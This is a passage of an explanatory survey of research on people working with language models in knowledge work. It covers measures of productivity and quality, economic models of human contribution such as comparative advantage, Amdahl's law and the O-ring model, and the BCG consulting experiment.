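# People working with language models in knowledge work: who does what, and the evidence on productivity and quality

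## What is compared, and how productivity and quality are measured

A language model is a program, trained on a very large body of text, that writes prose or computer code in reply to written instructions. Since 2022, programmers, consultants, financial analysts and researchers have used such models in their daily work. Economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much faster people work with them, whether the results are better, which parts people still do themselves, and whether a person still adds anything to what the model would produce alone. The published results differ widely. *Counting the Bandages* (Lijo, 2026) compares a 2023 experiment, in which developers finished a small programming task in 56% less time with a code-completion tool, with a 2025 trial, in which experienced open-source developers took 19% longer with that year's tools. Some of the gap reflects real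 differences in the people, tasks and tools, and some comes from choices about what to compare and what to count.

### The person, the model and the pair

Suppose an analyst has to send a client a one-page brief with figures from three companies' financial filings. She can write it without a model, send on whatever a model produces, or have a model draft it and then check the figures against the filings and rewrite what she dislikes. To measure the value of the collaboration, a researcher needs results for the person alone, the model alone, and the two together.

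Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, distinguish human augmentation, in which a person and a model together do better than the person alone, from human–AI synergy, in which they do better than either alone. *When Do Humans and Machines Truly Complement Each Other?* (2026) expresses these definitions as probabilities for questions with a right answer. Let X be the correct answer, H the person's answer, A the model's answer and F the pair's final answer. Augmentation requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(H = X), and synergy also requires Pr(F = X) > Pr(A = X).

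A pair can have augmentation without synergy. Suppose, with invented scores, that graders mark the briefs out of 100 and give the analyst 60 alone, the model 80 alone and the pair 72. The pair beats the analyst by 12 points, so the model has helped her, but it falls 8 points short of the model, so the client would have had a better brief if she had sent the model's draft unedited. If the model alone had scored only 65, the same 72 would count as synergy, even though the pair's work was the same.

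Vaccaro and colleagues describe an experiment that used the same interface, the same pool of participants and an equally accurate AI on several tasks. At spotting fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 55% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 69%. At identifying birds in photographs, people alone were right 81% of the time, the AI alone 73% and the two together 90%. They guess that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI, while people who are bad at it accept wrong suggestions (over-reliance) or reject right ones (under-reliance). The experiment did not test that guess directly.

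Augmentation is the right measure where law or safety requires a person in the loop. Elsewhere, a firm could use either the person or the model alone, whichever works better, so it needs synergy to justify pairing them. Yet most experiments never test the model alone. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers on generative AI, and only 171 of them included the model alone. Most published productivity figures therefore measure augmentation and can't show whether there is synergy.

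### From assistants to agents

The tools have changed a good deal since the early experiments. An *assistant* is a language model that answers one request at a time, through chat or code completion. An *agent* takes many steps on its own between a person's instructions, such as reading files, running programs and editing work. The analyst might ask an assistant for a paragraph, read it and paste it in. If she uses an agent, she asks for the brief, and the model opens the filings, builds the table and drafts the text before she sees any of it. She still makes the planning decisions, such as what the brief should cover, but leaves many of the execution decisions, such as which file to open, to the agent.

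Programming went through this change early, and *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) gives the dates. GitHub Copilot, released in June 2022, suggested code as the developer typed. ChatGPT followed in November 2022, and by September 2023 the main code editors had chat built in. From early 2025, a model inside the editor could move through a project, change several files, run the tests and try again while the developer watched. From May 2025, a developer could assign a whole task and later receive a pull request, a proposed change to shared code that colleagues review and merge if they accept it.

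The well-known experiments on professional writing, customer support and consulting tested completion or chat. Their results apply to the models of the time, because the jagged frontier, the uneven boundary between tasks a model does well and similar-looking tasks it does badly, has since moved. *Agentic Delegation and the Language Frontier of Software Developers* (2026) claims that every study in the established literature on productivity had tested completion or chat. That is a little too strong, because the developers who took 19% longer with AI in a 2025 study mostly used Cursor, an editor with an agent in it.

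The kind of tool changes the result even when the model is the same. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 computer science students build a web page for a variant of tic-tac-toe with GPT-4.1, a 2025 model. Students were randomly assigned either an agent that edited the code directly or a chatbot that supplied only generic snippets of five lines or fewer. The agent group finished faster and more accurately. They then scored much lower than the chatbot group on questions about their own code, and did only slightly better when they had to extend it without the agent. The chatbot was more limited than anything a working programmer would choose, so the contrast is probably sharper than it would be in an office. Even so, using a chatbot experiment to predict the effect of agents would have given wrong answers about both speed and understanding.

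Agents also make task time harder to measure. Developers told METR (2026), a nonprofit that tests AI systems, that they could hardly say how long a task took, because they worked on something else while the agent ran.

### What researchers count

Time per task is the most natural measure, but it depends on when timing stops. Lijo gives two analysts the same model and the same brief, a job that takes 90 minutes by hand. One checks the draft against the filings, fixes two wrong figures and finishes in 34 minutes. The other reads the draft, likes it and finishes in six. The second analyst saves more time on this measure but leaves the wrong figures for someone else to deal with. Lijo would report time saved together with the extra errors that get through, and the correction time per error at which those errors cancel the saving. A tool that saves 18 minutes per task and lets through three extra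 errors per hundred tasks saves time overall only if an error takes less than 600 minutes to fix on average (18 ÷ 0.03).

Reviewing a model's draft can use up most of the time it saves. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test built by OpenAI from real work in 44 occupations, estimated that an expert needed 404 minutes for an average task. GPT-5 produced a draft in roughly 4.5 minutes, about 90 times faster. An expert then needed 109 minutes to review it, and graders preferred the draft to a human expert's version only 39% of the time. If the expert redoes the other 61% from scratch, the expected time is 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes. That makes the expert 1.12 times as fast, or 1.39 times if repeated attempts are allowed. This estimate is pessimistic, since many failed drafts need only repair. But if every draft takes 109 minutes to review, even a perfect and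 instant model could make the expert at most 404 ÷ 109, or about 3.7, times as fast.

Errors missed in review cause rework later, often for someone else. *Queue & AI* (2026) models this rework across whole workflows, where average time saved per task can overstate the organisation's gain.

Some studies measure productivity by counting completed tasks instead of timing them. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025), in *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work*, combined three company trials with 4,867 developers and found that those with a code-completion assistant completed 26% more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 points, so the true figure could plausibly lie between about 6% and 46%. Task counts can also mislead because tasks vary in size. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) point out in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* that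 developers with AI may split one job into several smaller ones, or write longer code that does the same thing. Saved time does not reliably turn into output either. The survey behind *Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.008) between the time people said they had saved and the change in their output.

Graders can disagree about quality. In GDPval, experts comparing unlabelled pieces of work agreed with each other 71% of the time. A grade for the finished piece also leaves out the effort behind it. *From Task Success to Productive Success* (Imai, İnan and Alikhani, 2026) measured that effort in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write, and counted the model's tokens at half weight because people read faster than they write. Two travel-planning sessions with the same top quality rating took 854 and 60,324 tokens, a seventyfold difference.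 Users' own ratings were not a reliable guide to effort.

Merged pull requests have passed a colleague's review, which makes them a better sign of usable work than lines of code, but they vary widely in size and a merge does not prove that the change mattered. A release, a packaged version of the software that people can install, is closer to a product, though it may have no users. Demirer and colleagues found that commits (saved sets of code changes) rose by 180% and releases by 30% among developers who had adopted every generation of tool. Revenue shows whether anyone paid, but it also changes with prices, demand and competitors, and it arrives late, so tracing a change in revenue to a writing tool is nearly impossible without a very good comparison group.

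### Longer, shorter, faster

Becker and colleagues define the effect of AI as the average time with AI divided by the average time without it, minus 1. A result of +19% means that tasks took 19% longer. In METR's later trial, the result for returning developers was −18%, or 18% less time, with an interval from −38% to +9%. People often call such a figure an "18% speedup", which Becker and colleagues admit is "a mild abuse of language". Speed is work per hour, so relative speed is 1 divided by the time ratio.

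| Reported result | Time with AI ÷ time without | Speed with AI ÷ speed without |
|---|---|---|
| 19% longer | 1 + 0.19 = 1.19 | 1 ÷ 1.19 = 0.84 (16% slower) |
| 18% less time | 1 − 0.18 = 0.82 | 1 ÷ 0.82 = 1.22 (22% faster) |
| Twice as fast | 1 ÷ 2 = 0.50 (50% less time) | 2.00 (100% faster) |

The scales drift apart as the effect grows. An 80% cut in time is a fivefold speed and a 90% cut is tenfold.

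The measured effect also depends on how the results are averaged. Lijo reanalysed the public data from the 2025 trial, which covered 246 tasks by 16 developers. Tasks took 19% longer with AI when averaging the proportional change per task, and 24% longer when comparing total hours. Both figures are correct, but the first gives a ten-minute fix as much weight as a day's work.

The measured gain also depends on which tasks researchers time. METR's May 2026 note gives the example of an engineer who spends a day on four documents and four pull requests, an hour each. AI halves the time a pull request takes but doesn't speed up documents. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, a gain of 33%. But the engineer keeps working eight hours and now finishes four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken twelve hours before, a gain of 50%. Under some simplifying assumptions,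 the gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer had not thought the extra pull requests worth doing when each took an hour. The gap widens if AI cuts a pull request from five hours to one, where METR's three figures become 67% for the old tasks, 124% for value and 200% for the new ones. Respondents to METR's 2026 survey of 349 technical workers seem to notice the difference, since their median answer was three times the speed but only 1.4 to 2 times the value.

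### How researchers tell the tool's effect from everything else

A randomised experiment uses chance to decide who gets the model, or which tasks allow it. Differences in skill and difficulty then tend to even out between the groups, and the remaining difference is the effect of the tool. Cui and colleagues randomised developers. Becker and colleagues had developers list their tasks beforehand and then randomised each task, so every developer worked under both conditions. Such an experiment measures averages but reveals little about individual tasks, since nobody does the same task fresh twice. Lijo calculates that the 2025 data are compatible with AI having helped on anywhere from 3% to 82% of the tasks.

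Randomisation prevents bias only among the people and tasks that enter a study. If those left out are different, the result can still be biased, which is called a selection effect. METR had this problem when it repeated its trial, starting in August 2025. Many developers refused to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% of those who took part said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without it. AI probably helps most on the missing tasks, so METR regards its estimate of the benefit as a likely lower bound, and as weak evidence in any case.

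When researchers cannot randomise who gets a tool, they often use difference-in-differences, which compares the change in a group that got the tool with the change over the same period in a group that did not. If one group's reports go from 10 sources to 14 while the other's go from 10 to 11, the estimated effect is 3 sources. *Generative AI for Analysts* (Xue, Zhang and Zhu, 2025) uses this method to study a language-model tool that the data vendor FactSet added to its platform in December 2023. It compares analysts' reports that cited FactSet with reports that did not, before and after the tool was added. The FactSet reports drew on 26% more distinct sources and came out sooner after earnings announcements, but their earnings forecasts became less accurate relative to others. Whether the reports appear to have improved therefore depends on whether quality is measured by the number of sources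 or by forecast accuracy. The drop in accuracy was concentrated among analysts with heavy workloads, and a forecasting program trained on the same information showed no such drop, which suggests that the cause was overload rather than worse information.

The comparison's main weakness is how it sorts reports into groups. Xue and colleagues could see which reports cited FactSet but not who used the tool. The share of reports citing FactSet also rose from about 25% to nearly 50%, so the makeup of that group changed. The main results held when they reweighted the reports and when they defined exposure by analyst and by brokerage.

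To combine studies that measured minutes, marks and error rates, researchers convert each result to Hedges' g, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation (the typical spread of individual scores), with a slight correction for small samples. If briefs written without a model average 60 with a standard deviation of 10, a g of 0.5 means that briefs written with one average about 65. In AutoAnalysis, people working with a model outperformed people working alone by an average g of 0.53. If scores follow a bell curve, a typical person with a model would score higher than roughly 70% of people without one. But the combination did worse than the better of the person and the model working alone, with an average g of −0.35. The studies behind both averages vary too much for either to predict the effect in a particular office. Gains in speed and accuracy also count equally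 in both.

No single study design answers every question about this work. Economic models can predict what a person should add to a capable language model before anyone has measured it. Controlled experiments on individuals and teams isolate the tool's effect, usually on short tasks, and a minority also test the model alone. Usage records show who plans and who checks in real work, but not what would have happened without the model. Company and code-repository data track work through to a finished product, but the firms and developers who adopt early are seldom typical. Surveys and case reports can address questions that the other methods cannot, but self-reports can be very inaccurate. In a 2025 trial, developers took 19% longer to complete tasks with AI, yet afterwards estimated that it had cut their time by 20%.

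## Economic models of what a person adds to a capable model

Economists have several explanations for why an analyst might still be useful when a new model drafts better briefs and checks figures more reliably than she does. Most of these explanations are older than language models. The model's capacity may be worth more on other work, and she frees some of it by doing part of the job herself. The model may be unable to do some steps, so her work on them limits what the whole job can produce. She may also catch the model's mistakes, which helps only if she rarely changes its correct answers to wrong ones.

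### Comparative advantage and its condition

Under the principle of comparative advantage, two producers should each do the work for which they have the lower opportunity cost, even if one of them is better at everything. Opportunity cost is the value of the best other use of a producer's time. In the textbook example, a venture capitalist who types faster than any secretary still hires one, because typing would take time he could spend on deals.

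The economist Noah Smith applied the principle to AI in *Plentiful, high-paying jobs in the age of AI*, a 2024 essay that he republished with clarifications in 2026. In his example, one unit of computing power can produce $1,000 of value as a doctor in a one-hour appointment, or $2,000 as an electrical engineer in the same time. A human doctor produces $200 in that hour. Although the AI produces five times as much as she does in the appointment, the total is higher if it does the engineering and she sees the patient, which gives $2,200. If the AI took the appointment, the total would be $1,000 plus whatever she could produce outside medicine, which Smith assumes is much less than $200.

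Comparative advantage protects human work only if something limits AI that does not limit people. According to Econlib's *AI and Comparative Advantage*, time limits people and computing power limits AI. A shortage of chips protects human work because human brains don't use them, but a shortage of energy or land does not, because people need those too. Smith takes the fate of horses seriously for this reason. Horses kept their comparative advantage in pulling things after motor vehicles arrived, but the urban land and human care they needed became more valuable in other uses, and their numbers collapsed. He expects chips to stay scarce because chip factories keep getting more expensive, and he favours some legal limit on data centres to keep them from taking too much land and energy.

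Smith also argues that people would keep the advantage however cheap computing became, since a richer society would find ever more valuable things to do with its AI. He may well be right that people would still have work, but that doesn't determine what the work would pay. In his example, an AI needs a fifth of a unit of computing power to match an hour of the human doctor's work, for which she charges $200. At $2,000 a unit, the computing costs $400, so she is cheaper. If computing became plentiful enough for the price to fall to $500 a unit, the AI's work would cost $100, and she could keep her job but charge no more than that, half her current pay. Epoch AI's *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* points out that comparative advantage is compatible even with a wage too low to buy food.

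Scarce computing affects an office only through the price of the model. If a model's draft costs less than the analyst's time and is at least as good, comparative advantage gives the firm no reason to have her draft, but it does give a reason to move her to other work, where she is less far behind the model. Comparative advantage is also not about synergy on a single brief, since the doctor and the AI in Smith's example never see the same patient. Whether the analyst improves a brief by working on it with the model depends on how the parts of the brief fit together.

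### The slowest step

Suppose a brief takes ten hours, with six spent on drafting, 2.5 on checking and 1.5 on deciding what to recommend. If a model makes drafting ten times faster, drafting takes 36 minutes, but the other four hours remain, so the whole job becomes 2.2 times as fast. Even instant drafting could not make it more than 2.5 times as fast. Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law.

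| Change to the ten-hour job | Drafting | Checking | Deciding | Total hours | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model | 6.0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 10.0 | 1.0× |
| Drafting ten times faster | 0.6 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.2× |
| Instant drafting | 0 | 2.5 | 1.5 | 4.0 | 2.5× |
| Drafting ten times faster, checking takes twice as long | 0.6 | 5.0 | 1.5 | 7.1 | 1.4× |
| Drafting ten times faster, checking takes half as long | 0.6 | 1.25 | 1.5 | 3.35 | 3.0× |

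Checking may well take longer with a model, because the analyst did not write the draft and doesn't know where it is weak. If checking takes twice as long, the overall speedup from drafting ten times as fast falls to 1.4 times. If it takes a little over three times as long, the model saves no time.

The table also shows why the remaining steps become more valuable. Before the model arrived, halving the checking time would have saved 12.5% of the job. Afterwards it saves 27%, about twice as much as making the drafts instant would save. Charles Jones, a Stanford economist, similarly notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people still have to decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test.

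The shares in this example are invented but plausible. In GDPval, reviewing a model's draft took 27% of the time an expert needed to do the whole task by hand. The gap Demirer and colleagues found between commits and releases is also consistent with later steps holding the work back, though other explanations could fit. The arithmetic leaves out quality. An analyst who can get drafts quickly might try three approaches before choosing one, which would take longer but could produce a better recommendation.

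### Quality, focus and the last step

In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer published the O-ring model of production quality, named after the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. In this model the qualities of the steps multiply, so one bad step can ruin the product. If each of five steps goes right 90% of the time, the whole goes right only 59% of the time. Improving one step also makes improvements in the others worth more.

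Gans and Goldfarb applied the model to AI in *O-Ring Automation* (2026). A worker divides a fixed amount of time among her steps, and the quality of each step rises with the time she gives it. When a machine takes over a step, she has more time for the rest.

Suppose the analyst spends one hour each on drafting, checking and deciding. The quality of each step equals the hours she spends on it, and output is the three qualities multiplied together, so her output is 1 × 1 × 1 = 1. If a model drafts at a quality of 1, she can spend an hour and a half on each of the other steps, and output rises to 1 × 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25. If the model also checks at that quality, she can spend all three hours deciding, and output rises to 1 × 1 × 3 = 3. If the model decides too, output falls back to 1. Because she can put the time she saves into the other steps, letting the model draft raises output as long as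 its drafts are more than about 44% as good as hers.

Now let the model improve equally at all three steps, and call its quality θ. With the analyst on the last step, output is 3θ². With the model doing everything, it is θ³. Leaving aside what each costs, the analyst adds the difference:

| Model's quality per step (θ) | Output with the analyst on the last step | Output of the model alone | What the analyst adds |
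|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 12 | 8 | 4 |
| 2.5 | 18.75 | 15.6 | 3.1 |
| 3 | 27 | 27 | 0 |

Her contribution first doubles as the model improves, then disappears. A study that measured it at θ = 2 would find it at its highest so far, but would not show that one more improvement in the model would eliminate it. The firm would replace her somewhat before θ reached 3, because doing so also saves her pay.

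Gans and Goldfarb conclude that labour income can rise when machines take over part of a job, and that firms may have to automate several steps at once for automation to be profitable. They criticise the common practice of scoring a job by the share of its tasks that AI can do, because when tasks depend on each other, the score overstates how many people will lose work. In slides for a February 2026 talk, Jones contrasts radiologists, whose pay could rise even if AI did 75% of their tasks, with Uber drivers, whose pay would fall because AI could do all of theirs.

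Alex Imas and a co-author, in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* (2026), compare two firms that could each spend $10 million to automate one task. In one firm, the worker has 19 other tasks and would stay. In the other, it is the worker's only remaining task, so the firm would also save the salary and has a much stronger reason to automate. Imas and his co-author therefore worry more about truck drivers than about management consultants. They add that higher productivity protects jobs only if customers buy much more when prices fall. If ten workers each make ten calculators a day instead of one, and customers want no more than before, nine workers lose their jobs.

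The weakest assumption in models of this kind, where quality depends on the hours a person spends, is that extra time keeps improving the work. Three hours of thought may produce a better recommendation than one hour, but it is unlikely to be three times as good, and if extra time adds nothing, the gain from focusing on fewer steps disappears. The model also ignores what people learn from the steps they give up. *Workflows and Automation*, a Stanford working paper, argues that automating the first few tasks in a closely linked group may add little, because workers keep doing some of them to stay good at the rest. An analyst who never drafts may get worse at checking, much as the students who used an agent in *(Im)Paired Programming* understood their own code less well.

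Handing work back and forth between people and AI also reduces the gains from automation. In *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026), the gain from automating a step depends on whether the neighbouring steps can join the same unbroken run of AI work. A firm may therefore give an agent a step that a person does slightly better, to avoid interrupting the run, and the benefits may appear only once the model is good enough to complete a long run.

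### When checking helps

Checking deserves its own calculation, because it is the step people most often expect to keep. Suppose a model answers correctly with probability m. A reviewer goes over every answer, leaves a right one alone with probability a, and repairs a wrong one with probability c. The share of right answers after review is

m·a + (1 − m)·c

The review helps only if this exceeds m, so a must be greater than 1 − c(1 − m)/m. Suppose the reviewer fixes 30% of the model's errors (c = 0.3). If the model is right 90% of the time, she helps only if she leaves more than 96.7% of its correct answers alone. If the model is right 98% of the time, she has to leave more than 99.4% alone.

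Suppose a reviewer with a = 97% checks 1,000 answers from each model. The 90% model makes 100 errors. She repairs 30 of them and spoils 27 of the 900 right answers, for a net gain of three right answers. The 98% model makes only 20 errors. She repairs six and spoils about 29 right answers, for a net loss of about 23. Her skill is the same in both cases, but the better model leaves her fewer errors to repair and more right answers to spoil. Experiments that also test the model alone have measured such losses from human review.

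Her review can improve the results if she checks fewer answers. Suppose software flags 50 of the 98% model's answers as doubtful, including 15 of the model's 20 errors. The model is right on only 70% of those 50, so she needs to leave just over 87% of the right answers alone to repair as many answers as she spoils. If she leaves 97% of them alone, she repairs four or five errors and spoils about one right answer.

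The formula counts every error equally, which suits a multiple-choice test better than an audit. Reviewing all 1,000 answers from the 98% model becomes worthwhile if each error the reviewer repairs would have done at least five times as much harm as each one she introduces. The formula also holds a and c fixed, but c could fall if a better model's remaining errors are harder to spot, or if the reviewer loses practice in the way *Workflows and Automation* implies. It leaves out the reviewer's time and the chance that she improves an answer that was already acceptable.

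### Whether growth needs human labour

Economists also use weak links to estimate how much a whole economy gains from AI. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, describe how easily one task can make up for another by a number σ, the elasticity of substitution. When σ is below 1, even an infinite amount of one task cannot replace another. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that make up a share s of costs, output grows by a factor of

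(1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ ÷ (1 − σ))

With their preferred σ of 0.3, making software, about 2% of the economy, infinitely productive would raise output by less than 1%. Doing the same for all cognitive labour, which they put at a third of the economy, would raise it by 18%. The gain depends heavily on σ, and for cognitive labour it is 50% at a σ of 0.5, while at 0.75 output more than triples. They base their choice of σ on estimates of how easily machines replace labour, and on the fall in the share of income paid to computers from about 4.3% to 3.0% after 2000, even as computing power grew rapidly. The formula holds the output of all other tasks fixed, so it leaves out what displaced workers would produce elsewhere.

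Jones and Tonetti also consider what happens if machines never learn to do 5% of tasks, such as running a kindergarten class or negotiating a delicate deal. Infinite productivity on the other 95% would multiply output by about 3.6. Growth would then slow to the rate at which people get better at the remaining tasks, and human labour would matter more than ever. But past predictions about which tasks machines can't do have a poor record. *What Will Remain for People to Do*, an essay from the Knight First Amendment Institute, describes how economists once thought machines could do only routine work, and how machines later took on non-routine work too.

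Restrepo (2025), in *We Won't be Missed*, works out what follows if no such tasks remain. He assumes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) can do any work a person can, given enough computing power, and that computing power grows without limit. He separates bottleneck work, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which people value but growth does not require. His examples of bottleneck work include producing energy and advancing science, and his examples of supplementary work include hospitality, design and customer support.

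Comparative advantage seems to imply that people would specialise in some of the bottleneck work. Restrepo's answer is that the amount people can do is fixed, so their share of the work would hold back everything else as computing grew. It would therefore pay to put computers on that work too. Once computers can do all of it, people and computers add to each other instead of multiplying each other's output. If all work is bottleneck work, output becomes

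Y = A × (Q + H)

where Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power it would take to replace all human workers, and A is the output from one unit. A worker earns A times the computing power needed to replace her, however rich the economy becomes. Suppose that replacing ten analysts would take ten units. In an economy with 100 units of computing power, they produce 10 ÷ 110, or 9%, of output. With 10,000 units they produce 0.1%. Their pay is the same in both cases, while output is 91 times larger.

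People might permanently keep some supplementary work because computing power has better uses, but their pay would stay below the cost of having computers do it. Restrepo shows that total wages would be at least as high as before AGI if computing power and labour are the only scarce resources. This result can fail if other resources, such as land, are also scarce. Epoch AI bases its pessimistic case on this point and guesses that there is a one in three chance of wages falling below subsistence within 20 years. That guess is not derived from the model, and people could still live on other income.

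*Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) challenges the assumption that computers will take over every bottleneck. Perception and movement, which people find easy, can take enormous computing power. If automating physical bottlenecks takes enough of it, people could keep doing that work for a long time, and labour would keep a positive share of income. That would help electricians more than analysts, whose work mostly takes little computing power to automate. *Data-Driven Automation* (Farboodi, Koh and Xia, 2026) reaches a conclusion closer to Restrepo's through different reasoning. It finds that growth explodes while long-run wages stagnate, although the last stretch of automation is always slow.

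### Reasons to keep a person who does not improve the result

All of these models value a person by what she adds to output. *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) uses a language model to classify tasks, and its instructions include two other reasons for a person to do a task. Law or an institution may require a person to do it, or the task may lose its value if an AI does it.

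Customers' preference for human work is the hardest of these to judge. MIT FutureTech's *What will be scarce?* describes how Starbucks, which sells a product that machines can easily make, automated much of its work and then reversed course. Restrepo doubts that such a preference would hold against a far better service. He asks whether parents would keep a sick child from a superior AI doctor because it lacked "the human touch". Both views may be right, since people go to a café partly for the company and to a doctor mainly to get well. A client who receives a brief by email seldom sees who drafted it, so the analyst probably gains little from this preference. Even where the preference is strong, it may support few jobs. *On Comparative Advantage and AGI* notes that people still keep horses for entertainment, but far fewer horses than before the car.

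Accountability matters more in professional work. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) argues that AI pushes down the price of ordinary knowledge work, but less where errors are costly, where buyers cannot easily judge expertise, or where regulation requires a responsible human. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) predicts that people will remain valuable as "verifiers of last resort", because unchecked work by AI agents can create legal liability. It calls this position precarious because AI is getting better at measuring and checking results.

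A firm that needs an accountable person may not need her to edit every answer. With the 98% model, the reviewer in the example above would do less damage if she took responsibility for the work and changed only the answers she had strong reason to doubt. But legislators and professional bodies decide when to change the rules that require a human reviewer, so a firm may have to keep paying for full reviews long after they have started to lower the quality of the work.

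## Controlled experiments on writing, consulting and data analysis

Reviewers can do harm by changing a model's right answer or accepting a wrong one. Since 2023, researchers have run randomised experiments in which only some participants may use a model on a set task, and graders score everyone's work. People with a model usually worked faster and wrote better text. On a few tasks where the models available at the time tended to make mistakes, they did worse than people working without one.

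### Short writing tasks

Many later experiments build on a 2023 study by Shakked Noy and Whitney Zhang. They gave college-educated professionals short writing tasks and let some use ChatGPT. Those with ChatGPT finished sooner and wrote better texts. *Generative AI and Changes to Knowledge Work* notes that weaker workers gained more than strong ones. That version of ChatGPT is long out of date, and current models could write most such texts from a single instruction, so the result is now mainly of historical interest. The study also did not show how ChatGPT would affect work that takes more judgement.

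### The Boston Consulting Group experiment

*Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (Dell'Acqua et al., 2026) reports a 2023 experiment with Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy that hires around 1% of its applicants. The 758 participants, most of them early in their careers, made up about 7% of the firm's consultants below management level. The working paper came out in September 2023, and *Organization Science* published the study in 2026.

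The researchers randomly assigned 385 of the consultants to a product-development task and the other 373 to a business case. Within each task, they randomly split the consultants into three groups. One worked without a model, one had GPT-4 (the late April 2023 version) through a chat window like ChatGPT's, and one had the same tool plus videos and documents on how to write good prompts. Everyone first did a similar task without AI as a baseline. The consultants had reason to try hard, because the bottom 5% lost a recognition that counts towards the annual bonus and the firm praised the top 20% to their supervisors.

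In the product-development task, consultants answered 18 questions about developing a new shoe for a neglected market, from concept to launch. They listed at least ten ideas, divided the market into segments, drafted a press release and wrote a memo to motivate staff. An executive at a large shoe company confirmed that the steps closely matched the company's own process. Three business-school students scored each answer from 1 to 10. Before the experiment, the researchers had checked that GPT-4 could do these tasks well from simple prompts.

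| | No model | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompt training |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Shoe task:** average quality (1–10) | 4.38 | 5.68 | 5.86 |
| Share of questions completed | 82% | 91% | 93% |
| Minutes to reach the last question | 84 | 61 | 65 |
| **Brand case:** correct recommendation | 84% | 71% | 60% |
| Minutes spent | 38 | 31 | 26 |
| Coherence of the argument (1–10) | 5.86 | 6.90 | 7.33 |

The quality gain on the shoe task averaged 32% and was unusually consistent from person to person. The published test statistics imply that a randomly chosen consultant with GPT-4 had a higher average score than a randomly chosen one without it about 93% of the time, or 98% if the consultant with GPT-4 had also had the prompt training. Consultants with GPT-4 reached the last question in about 25% less time, but the researchers had made that question long enough to fill the remaining time, so they did not finish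 the session earlier.

The size of the gain depends on who does the grading and what they grade. When GPT-4 graded the answers, consultants without a model scored 7.1 instead of 4.4, so a gain of almost as many points was only 17–19%. Graders with experience in footwear design scored all 18 questions again and found larger gains, of 36–39%. But when such graders scored each shoe idea separately, for creativity alone, the gain shrank to 12–14%. GPT-4 may have helped consultants more with developing and presenting ideas than with coming up with them.

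### The brand case

Dell'Acqua and colleagues adapted the business case from those BCG uses in job interviews, and designed it so that consultants couldn't finish it by pasting the instructions into GPT-4. Consultants had to tell a chief executive which of a company's brands had the most growth potential, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet looked complete, but details in the interviews pointed to a different brand than the spreadsheet did. GPT-4, given all the material and the instructions, tended to recommend the wrong one.

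Consultants without a model chose correctly 84% of the time, compared with 71% for those with GPT-4 and 60% for those who also had the training. On average, the two GPT-4 groups scored 19 percentage points lower than the group without a model. This drop is described in the paper's abstract as "19% less likely", while BCG reported it in its own 2023 account as a 23% fall in performance. The figures are consistent because 19 points is about 23% of 84.

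GPT-4 saved time on the case, so consultants using it produced no fewer right recommendations per hour. Going by the group averages, consultants working alone on ten hours of such cases would have produced about 13 right recommendations and two or three wrong ones. With GPT-4 they would have produced about 14 right and six wrong, and with the training as well, about 14 right and nine wrong. GPT-4 without the training saved 6.8 minutes per case but added 14 wrong answers per hundred cases. By Lijo's break-even calculation, it saved time overall only if a wrong recommendation took less than about 49 minutes to put right (6.8 ÷ 0.139). Advice to invest in the wrong brand would usually do a company far more harm than 49 minutes of extra work.

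Wrong answers were also harder to spot. Other BCG consultants and business students, who did not know the right answer, rated how coherent and persuasive each recommendation was. Recommendations written with GPT-4 scored 18–25% higher. The advantage held among wrong recommendations, though that comparison is rough because only about 20 consultants without a model got the case wrong. Wrong recommendations written with GPT-4 scored roughly 7 out of 10, while right ones written without it averaged 6. A manager who judged these reports by how persuasive they were would often have preferred the wrong advice.

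Surprisingly, the prompt training, which raised quality a little on the shoe task, seems to have lowered it on the brand case. The gap between the trained and untrained groups was only borderline significant (p = 0.08), so it may be due to chance. If it is real, one plausible reason is that trained consultants trusted the tool more, which would fit with their spending the least time on the case.

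Most consultants with GPT-4 still got the case right, so they must have either overruled it or steered it to the right answer. On this task, consultants with GPT-4 did worse than consultants without it, but probably better than GPT-4 would have done alone. The experiment did not test GPT-4 alone, so it cannot measure the second difference.

The evidence for harm outside the frontier comes from this one case, which Dell'Acqua and colleagues acknowledge as a limitation. Their preregistered plan included neither the idea of a jagged frontier nor a detailed description of the tasks. The loss on the brand case is still convincing, because the researchers randomised who had the model and the answer was either right or wrong. But the experiment does not show how much of a consultant's ordinary work resembled the brand case.

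### Dividing the work or mixing it

The researchers also described two ways consultants used GPT-4. "Centaurs" divide the work between themselves and the model, while "cyborgs" go back and forth with the model at every step. An analyst working as a centaur might decide what a brief should argue, check the figures herself and have the model write the prose. As a cyborg, she might ask for an opening paragraph, object to it, rewrite half of it and have the model continue from there.

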